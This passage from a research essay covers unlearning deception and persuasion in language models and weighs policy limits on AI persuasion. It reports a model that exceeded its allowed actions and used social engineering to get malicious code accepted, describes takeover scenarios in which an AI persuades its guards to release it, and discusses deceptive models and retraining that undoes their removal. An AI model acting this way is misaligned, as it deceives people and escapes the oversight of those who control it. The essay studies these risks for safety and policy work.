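|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers under pressure, % | 66.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Change in MMLU score, points | | +0.7 | −0.7 |
| Secrets kept, out of 30 | 27 | 2 | 28 |
| Ordinary instructions followed, % | 94.2 | 74.8 | 93.6 |
| Answers flagged as deceptive after ten steps of retraining, % | | 65.2 | 59.3 |

The model trained on honest answers lost almost all of its ability to keep a secret, but its MMLU score did not fall. A developer who removed a model's ability to persuade and then checked only MMLU could likewise miss serious damage to its ability to explain.

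PACT shows that careful training can avoid much of this damage, but the removal did not last. Ten steps of training on deceptive answers brought the rate of answers flagged as deceptive back to 59.3%, not far below the original model's 71.1%. The automated flags overcount deception somewhat, but not enough to explain the reversal.

The same kind of retraining also gives a rough test of the removal standard. When Tang and Khanna applied it to the original QwQ-32B, the model became deceptive on only 44% of the questions it had previously answered honestly. Restoring deception therefore seems to have been easier than creating it. The comparison is imperfect because the questions the original model answered honestly may have been those on which it was hardest to train it to deceive.

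Adding simulated retraining to the unlearning process made the removal last through ten steps of retraining, but the removal failed after 25, and the model followed its instructions even less closely. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) finds a similar weakness in other unlearning methods, which can stop a model from producing unwanted output but leave it able to relearn that output quickly. The paper proposes weakening the signals inside the network through which later training would teach the ability.

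Tang and Khanna's models also kept the ability to deceive. The versions they tested could still play deceptive roles in games and fiction and argue for an assigned side. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to reduce dishonesty without losing honest argument. However, Tang and Khanna recorded only whether the models did these tasks, not how persuasive they were.

### Suppressing internal features and neurons

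A more targeted approach first identifies which parts of a model's internal activity accompany the unwanted ability. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity down into many "features", only a few of which are active at once. It selects features that are much more active on hazardous texts than on harmless texts about the same field. It then trains the model to suppress those features on hazardous texts and leave its activity on harmless texts unchanged.

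In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on questions about hazardous biology fell from 68.3% to 30.9%. Accuracy on ordinary biology fell only from 76.8% to 74.1%, and the MMLU score from 61.2% to 60.3%. But the model's fluency score on prompts about genetics, infection and similar biology topics fell from 1.24 to 0.77 out of 2. A loss like this could matter more for persuasion than a few points on a multiple-choice test, since the aim is to keep good explanations.

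*Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (Li, Sun and Weng, 2025) targets whole skills: solving maths problems, writing Python code, and understanding particular languages. In most tests, its best method lowered performance on the chosen skill by more than 80%, and on other skills and MMLU by less than 10%.

The method records the range of neuron activity that, for example, maths questions usually cause. If a new question causes activity within that range, the system stops and replies that the query is not valid. In one model, with the right setting, the detector caught nearly all the maths questions and none of the coding ones. This is closer to refusing than to forgetting, because the model's parameters stay the same and anyone who controls the software can switch the detector off.

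The researchers also tried changing the activity of individual neurons, which did more damage to other skills. They found that the same neurons often respond to both programming terms and numbers. Maths and coding are still easier to tell apart than persuading and explaining. A request to explain a tax and a request to argue for it may contain nearly the same words, so a detector would have to respond to the difference in aim. A user could also hide a persuasive aim by asking the model to explain why supporters like the tax.

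### Work on persuasion itself

No published study appears to have removed persuasive ability from a language model and tested its remaining abilities. *Safety Cases* (2024), which discusses how developers could justify claims that an AI system is safe, considers an AI that persuades people to help it escape control. It plausibly argues that unlearning the skills for such strategies might be impossible without damaging general reasoning.

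Chang and colleagues tried to make a model attempt persuasion unasked by changing its internal activity. They compared the model's activity in 36 pairs of examples, each with one attempt to persuade and one reply without an attempt, and pushed its activity in the direction of the difference. This did not reliably work, although fine-tuning did. If attempts to persuade depended on a single direction, researchers could try to prevent them by removing that direction. The result suggests that they may not depend on one, at least in this small model, though the researchers may have picked a poor direction.

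*From Passive to Persuasive* (2025) uses a similar technique to add narrower behaviours, such as emotional support, counter-offers and strategic politeness. Increasing the strength of the technique soon damaged the text. One further increase added very little emotional expression but raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 64%. The study did not test subtracting the behaviours.

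Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, trained probes on the internal activity of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as it read conversations. With about 100 examples of each kind, the probes learned to estimate whether the persuadee had been persuaded, whether the persuader was using logic, emotion or credibility, and the persuadee's personality.

The probes made some mistakes. In one conversation about giving to charity, the estimated chance of success dropped when the person refused to donate but rose again when they said "Have a nice day!" The strategy categories were also hard to define. GPT-4 and a human annotator often disagreed about which strategy a message used, with an agreement score of 0.33, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

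More importantly for removal, the Llama model was reading conversations by people and other models, not persuading anyone itself, so the probes show only that it can recognise persuasion. It might use different internal activity to persuade, in which case erasing what the probes found would leave that ability intact. Erasing it could also make the model worse at warning users about manipulative messages.

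### Why persuasion is harder to remove than facts

Even for a famous song, it is hard to identify all the texts a model would need to forget. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) searched one training collection for the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up" and found fragments in at least 147 documents. They also found the lyrics elsewhere, in a computer program and a sandwich review. When they used a keyword search to choose the texts to forget, unlearning reduced the number of passages that models could reproduce by 21.4% on average for the works requested for removal, and by 23.4% for works that nobody had asked to remove.

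Unlike a song, persuasion has no fixed wording to search for. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) argues that removing dangerous knowledge and removing toxic language may be different problems that need different methods. Persuasion may be even less like a body of facts than toxic language is, because toxic language often contains recognisable words and a persuasive message may not.

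Persuasion also uses many skills that a good tutor needs and that developers want to keep. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) describes the same difficulty with dual-use knowledge, whose harm depends on the context. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that unlearning can already make models safer, but also that it impairs some good uses.

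If a model can't persuade but can still explain, a user could assemble a persuasive case from its explanations without retraining it. Suppose a developer has made a model unable to argue for a tax. A user could still ask it which groups would gain from the tax, what evidence supporters cite, and how economists have answered the main objections. Each answer would be an ordinary explanation, and together they would make a decent case. By contrast, a model that has never seen the instructions for making a particular toxin can't piece them together from what it knows about cooking.

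Removing persuasive ability may still be possible. Li and colleagues separated maths from coding even though the two share neurons, and PACT greatly reduced deception while keeping abilities that a cruder method destroyed. Some parts of persuasion, such as inventing evidence or faking a friendship, may be much easier to isolate than the ability to make a good case. But the most durable results came from removing a body of knowledge, and the best result for removing a behaviour was reversed after ten steps.

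### An experiment that would test removal

Researchers could test removal directly with an open model that already persuades well. They would need four versions: the original, one trained to refuse to persuade, one with persuasive ability removed, and one put through the same removal process with an unrelated target, such as knowledge of football. The football version would show how much damage the process does regardless of its target.

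The experiment would have three parts:

1. People would talk with each version about harmless policy proposals that the removal process had not covered. The model would have instructions to persuade, and the researchers would try several wordings and record refusals separately.
2. Other people would read each version's neutral explanations and take a quiz. Experts who did not know which version wrote what would judge its open arguments for accuracy, relevance and answers to objections.
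3. The researchers would retrain the edited version in stages until it persuaded as well as the original. They would compare the cost with that of teaching persuasion to a similar model trained from the start on filtered text.

Experts would have to judge the arguments because counting how many readers agreed would measure persuasion again. Even a neutral explanation may change some opinions, since people who learn that a tax would cost them nothing may come to like it. The experiment should therefore include a group that reads the original model's neutral explanation and then rates the proposal. If that explanation moves people by 3 points, researchers should expect a model that explains equally well to move them by about 3 points too, rather than zero.

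The number of people needed depends on how precise the results have to be. If individual changes of view have a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error for the difference between two groups of *n* people is

1.96 × 20 × √(2/*n*)

With 3,100 people in each group, this is about 1 point. Four versions, a control group and the neutral-explanation group would take 18,600 people, fewer than in the single-message experiment on model size. The quiz and the retrained versions would need more people. Simulated persuadees could help decide which stages of retraining to test on people.

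The table shows some possible results, with invented numbers. The neutral explanation moves people by 3 points.

| Version | Persuasive effect, points | Gain on the quiz, points | Restoration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 20 | |
| Trained to decline | 0 | 20 | 0.01 |
| Persuasion removed, explanation damaged | 3 | 8 | 0.9 |
| Persuasion removed, explanation intact | 3 | 19 | 0.9 |

A single model with the result in the last row would show that persuasion can be separated from explanation, provided the experts also rated the arguments highly and the retraining was extensive in absolute terms. The result in the row above would count against separation only if many different methods produced it, because a single failure could be due to the method.

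## Whether limiting AI persuasion is worth its cost

Even if developers could cleanly remove persuasive ability, they would still have to decide whether to, because a model that can steer voters can also talk someone out of a false belief about vaccines. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European Union treat the risk of AI persuasion differently, but none requires developers to make models less persuasive.

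### Three decisions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and which safeguards a model needs before release. The first version, from 2023, included persuasion as one of its main categories. A model would have reached the highest risk level if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025.

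Since then, OpenAI has tracked an ability only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path to harm and a way to measure the ability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. People must not have been able to cause the harm with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI says that persuasion does not meet the criteria, but does not say which ones it fails. It seems likely to fail the last two, since propaganda is much older than 2021 and usually works slowly.

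OpenAI also argues that many persuasion risks need solutions from society as a whole. It addresses other persuasion risks through rules on how its models behave, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. The framework still covers some of the risk under other names. For example, OpenAI studies whether models could deceive the people overseeing them, or trick people as one step in a longer attack.

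*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary, accepts that society has to respond but denies that this excuses OpenAI. It also cites an evaluation by o3, an OpenAI model, which found the company's argument unconvincing and recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category. Current models seem well short of the old top level for persuasion. In the 2026 contest with expert persuaders, about half of the people who opposed a proposal did not support it after talking with the AI, and none of them had to act against their own interests.

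By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe additional harm. Before releasing such a model, Google would have to add safeguards, such as monitoring and further safety training, and make a structured case that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company calls the threshold exploratory because research on severe harm from manipulation has just begun.

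Google recommends protecting such a model from theft as strongly as one that could help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. It argues against costlier security because manipulation causes harm more slowly and society can defend itself. OpenAI gave similar reasons for leaving persuasion out of its framework.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. This category covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, and is included because of the threat to democracy and fundamental rights. OpenAI signed the code, so it has to assess manipulation for the European market even though it dropped manipulation from its own framework.

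Much of the disagreement is about what counts as severe harm. A hidden campaign that swung a national election by two points might kill nobody and do no measurable economic damage. It would fall below OpenAI's threshold but within the EU's definition.

### Persuasion as a route to power

The case for stricter limits rests largely on harms that have not happened yet. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed social manipulation as one of a few abilities that could let an AI system gain power. A system that was good at it could recruit human supporters or persuade the people guarding it to let it out.

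Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that persuasion could be disastrous even if no AI system wanted power. Companies, governments and political movements would use tools that find the most convincing argument for any conclusion and audience. People could then lose the ability to think clearly together about AI just when they most needed it. A year later, Beth Barnes worried that this could happen even if developers solved alignment in the narrow sense of making AI do what users want. People might still not be wise enough to stop persuasive systems from distorting how they reflect on their own values. Barnes was unsure whether to treat persuasion as a separate threat or as one example of a broader problem.

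In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) combines these worries, arguing that superhuman persuasion plays a key part in many of the earliest and most likely routes to an AI takeover. Even without a takeover, it could spread false beliefs that leave people less able to handle the arrival of superhuman AI, or lock in preferences that they would have given up after better reflection. Linch uses "superhuman" to mean clearly better than the best human politicians and diplomats, and does not assume that any sequence of words could work like hypnosis.

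Linch has since become somewhat less confident that superhuman persuasion will arrive before AI can fully automate AI research. If automated research comes first, it could quickly produce many dangerous abilities at once, and a limit on persuasion alone would achieve less.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a way for AIs to influence people that depends less on eloquence. An official who relies on an AI adviser may come to trust it because its advice keeps turning out well. The same AI systems may also influence the official's allies and voters, and much of what they all read. According to the essay, the truth would probably not win out, because people rarely hold out against a view that everyone they trust shares. Making models worse at arguing would do little to reduce this kind of influence, since the official might accept a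 one-line recommendation.

A model has already used persuasion to reach another goal. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which a model went beyond what it was allowed to do, including by using social engineering to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

One reply to the argument about advisers is that politicians have always depended on experts with biases and interests of their own, and democracies have survived. This is reassuring as long as politicians can understand the subject and ask a rival expert. They may not be able to if the subject becomes too hard for any human to follow, or if all the available advisers are copies of a few models.

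Another reply is that persuasion is usually good for the person persuaded. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that the easiest way to get someone to do something is to show truthfully that it is in their interest. He compares a good persuader to a trader who profits by arranging deals that benefit both sides. An AI could become superhuman at finding such deals without manipulating anyone.

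If Binder is right, a general limit on persuasion would prevent many beneficial deals, while a ban on manipulation would still leave AI with a lot of influence. But people can benefit from each deal and still lose control over time. For example, if an AI finds ten offers that would each benefit a minister, it can pick the one that gives the AI's owner the most power.

### Does the laboratory effect carry over?

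Simon objects, more practically, that persuading people is easier than getting their attention. In most experiments, researchers pay people to talk with the chatbot, but outside experiments a chatbot has to persuade people who may never reply.

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

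| Kind of persuasion | Change in attitude, standard deviations | Change on a two-option policy question, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

The open conversation had more than ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

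The large effect of the open conversation also suggests that laboratory studies measure a real effect, but they don't measure how often such conversations happen. Covert persuasion may have failed because the policy rarely came up, or because arguments subtle enough to go unnoticed are weak. If the first explanation is right, covert persuasion could work better on a topic people ask about every day, such as their health, because a chatbot would get many more chances to influence them.

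A small average effect can also matter if it reaches enough people. If covert persuasion shifted 1% of 100 million voters, a million people would change their answer. But the experiment covered only one policy, and an effect this small is hard to distinguish from zero.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for signs of AI persuasion in the 2026 US midterm elections and found almost none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of this but lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli argues that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have beaten their polls.

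This evidence has clear weaknesses. The laboratory results that worry people come mostly from conversations, which differ from AI-generated advertisements. Many other things also affect elections, and when polls are off by four points, an effect of half a point could easily go unnoticed.

Tadepalli's figures on campaign chatbots are more relevant. When one campaign used a chatbot to text voters, only 1.7% of the people it targeted replied. At that rate, a campaign that texted 100,000 voters would get 1,700 replies. If the chatbot then changed the minds of 21% of those who replied, as the open conversation did in the field experiment, it would win over about 360 voters, or 0.36% of those texted. Even a very persuasive model would achieve little if so few people replied.

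Tadepalli also points to OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations, in which none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale measuring their spread. But OpenAI can report only the operations it detects, and these involved much older models. So the lack of visible success is decent evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a modest one.

In an earlier article, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) estimates that AI's persuasive ability in the broad sense, including building relationships and leading movements, is between that of a typical person and that of a typical professional. Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments, but slow adoption could also explain that lack. In the later article, Linch notes that industries built on persuasion use language models about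 as much as other office work does, and far less than software engineering does. Their limited use may mean that the models don't help them much, or that they haven't yet learned how to use them.

Laboratory studies may understate what models can do, because ethical rules stop researchers from letting a model lie freely. OpenAI had contractors rate arguments like those on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and GPT-4o scored at about the 78th percentile of human writers. Researchers from Zurich later ran the model on the forum without telling its users. Linch reports that its accounts changed minds at a rate that put them at about the 98th percentile, sometimes by inventing identities such as a trauma counsellor. The two figures measure different things. Also, people post on that forum because they want to hear counterarguments, so the AI already had their attention.

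An AI has the same advantage in shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose an e-book from a real catalogue, sometimes with help from a chatbot that promoted sponsored titles. When the researchers didn't limit how the chatbot could persuade, 61.2% chose a sponsored book. Even when participants were warned and the sponsored books were labelled, persuasion clearly worked better than just showing people those books. Laboratory results probably apply best to cases like this one, where people go to a chatbot for a recommendation.

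### What people would lose

The best-documented benefit of AI persuasion is correcting false beliefs. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and that the reduction persisted two months later. By contrast, more than half of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions had disappeared after a month in the 2025 conversation study. Corrections may last longer because people remember the evidence, or because they hear fewer arguments for an obscure conspiracy theory than for a political position.

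Evidence of such durability is unusual. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, found that nearly all experiments measured people's views only immediately after the conversation. Costello and colleagues cite further studies in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories and addressed scepticism about climate change and vaccines. Simon suggests that AI persuasion could also help people quit smoking. A general limit on persuasion would make AI less effective for all of these uses.

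Limiting persuasion would also affect teaching. A tutor who corrects a pupil's misconception about decimals is deliberately changing a belief, so a model trained not to change people's beliefs might answer the pupil's question without correcting the misconception.

The benefit to people with few resources is less certain. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia. Parsi was personally against AI but decided to use chatbots to text voters because they can hold far more conversations than staff and volunteers. A campaign with hardly any volunteers gains the most, but a rich opponent can use the same tool.

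Cost estimates suggest that AI has a moderate advantage over traditional methods of persuading voters. Simon cites research that puts the cost per persuaded voter at $48 to $75 with AI and $100 with traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. If a developer made its model 30% less persuasive and the cost of reaching people stayed the same, the AI figure would rise to between $69 and $107, and much of the saving would disappear.

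### Comparing the limits

The table compares five kinds of limit, using results from earlier experiments where they exist.

| Limit | What it might prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Making the model less persuasive in general | About 30% of the effect, if it worked like the cap on length and speed | People feel they learn less, and honest persuasion suffers too |
| Withholding personal data | About 5% of the effect in short political conversations | Tutors and assistants forget what they knew about the user |
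| A truthfulness rule | About 60% of the rise in belief when promoting conspiracy theories, but little on questions of value | Slightly weaker debunking, at most |
| Refusing certain requests | Nearly all persuasion on the topics covered, until someone gets around the refusal | Legitimate advocates lose help with those topics |
| Restricting who can use the model to persuade, and at what scale | Large campaigns on the developer's own service | Small campaigns lose a cheap way to reach voters |

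All five share the weakness of binding only the developers who adopt them and the users who stay with those developers. A health service would probably keep using a mainstream model after its developer made it less persuasive, while someone running a disinformation campaign could switch to an open model. A general limit could therefore remove more good persuasion than bad. Google DeepMind says its own safeguards will do little for society unless other developers adopt similar ones.

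Of these options, a truthfulness rule has the best balance of benefits and drawbacks, but developers may have little commercial reason to adopt one. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, people rated the AI as more informative and collaborative when it promoted a conspiracy theory than when it argued against one. They also trusted AI more afterwards. A company that trained its model only on user ratings might therefore reward it for promoting conspiracy theories.

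Developers and regulators could also leave the model as it is and warn the people it talks to. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people in the UK, in which a chatbot argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot was less persuasive when people knew it was trying to persuade them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning before the conversation also gave people some protection.

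Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. Requiring companies to also disclose when the AI is meant to persuade would do little to limit its ability to explain things. But propagandists would ignore the requirement, and the shopping experiment shows that much of the persuasive effect can remain even after a warning.

### A break-even example

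Suppose a developer could make its chatbot 30% less persuasive. The following numbers are all invented:

- Each year, 10 million people ask the chatbot about something on which they hold a harmful false belief. It leads 5% of them to a better decision, worth $200 each, for a total benefit (*B*) of $100 million.
- Someone uses the chatbot to push another 10 million people towards a bad decision, which costs $200 to each person who is persuaded. If a share *s* of them are persuaded, the total harm (*H*) is *s* × $2 billion.
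- The change makes the chatbot's explanations slightly worse, at a cost of 20 cents to each of 100 million users. This loss (*L*) is $20 million.

The yearly gain from making the chatbot less persuasive is then

gain = 0.3 × (*H* − *B*) − *L*

In the conspiracy experiments, a truthfulness rule reduced the rise in belief by about 61% and the effect of debunking by about 15%. If those figures applied here and the rule did not make explanations worse, the gain would be 0.61 × *H* − 0.15 × *B*.

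The field experiment suggests that *s* is 1% if the harmful persuasion is covert and 21% if it takes place in an open conversation.

| People persuaded to make a bad decision, % | Harm, $ million | Gain from a less persuasive chatbot, $ million | Gain from a truthfulness rule, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | −44 | −3 |
| 8.3 | 167 | 0 | 87 |
| 21 | 420 | 76 | 241 |

Making the chatbot less persuasive is worthwhile only if more than 8.3% of the people targeted are persuaded to make a bad decision. For the truthfulness rule, the threshold is about 1.2%, or about 2.5% if the rule fails to stop half of the harmful uses.

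The result depends most on how often harmful persuasion takes place in conversations that people willingly join. The other numbers matter less. For example, if the chatbot helped 10% of people with false beliefs instead of 5%, the break-even point for making it less persuasive would rise from 8.3% to 13.3%, which is still between the covert and open results. The calculation also assumes that good and bad persuasion reach the same number of people. If ten times as many people sought help as met a manipulator, a general limit would do more harm than good even at 21%.

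Including a catastrophe changes the calculation. Suppose an AI takeover would cost $100 trillion. Making the chatbot less persuasive would then make up for the $44 million loss in the first row if it reduced the yearly chance of a takeover by 1 in 2.3 million. Nobody can estimate a probability that precisely, or even be sure that the change would lower it. The risk could rise if less persuasive chatbots left people with more false beliefs about AI.

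Most of the catastrophic scenarios also involve systems that would not change if public chatbots were less persuasive, such as a trusted adviser to a government or a developer's most capable internal model. Google's manipulation threshold does not fully cover these systems, because it triggers safeguards only for models released outside the company. A separate threshold, for models that can evade basic oversight, requires Google to assess the risks of internal use as well. The risk of catastrophe is therefore a stronger reason to test whether internal models can manipulate their overseers, and to check important advice with independent experts and models, than to make public chatbots less persuasive.
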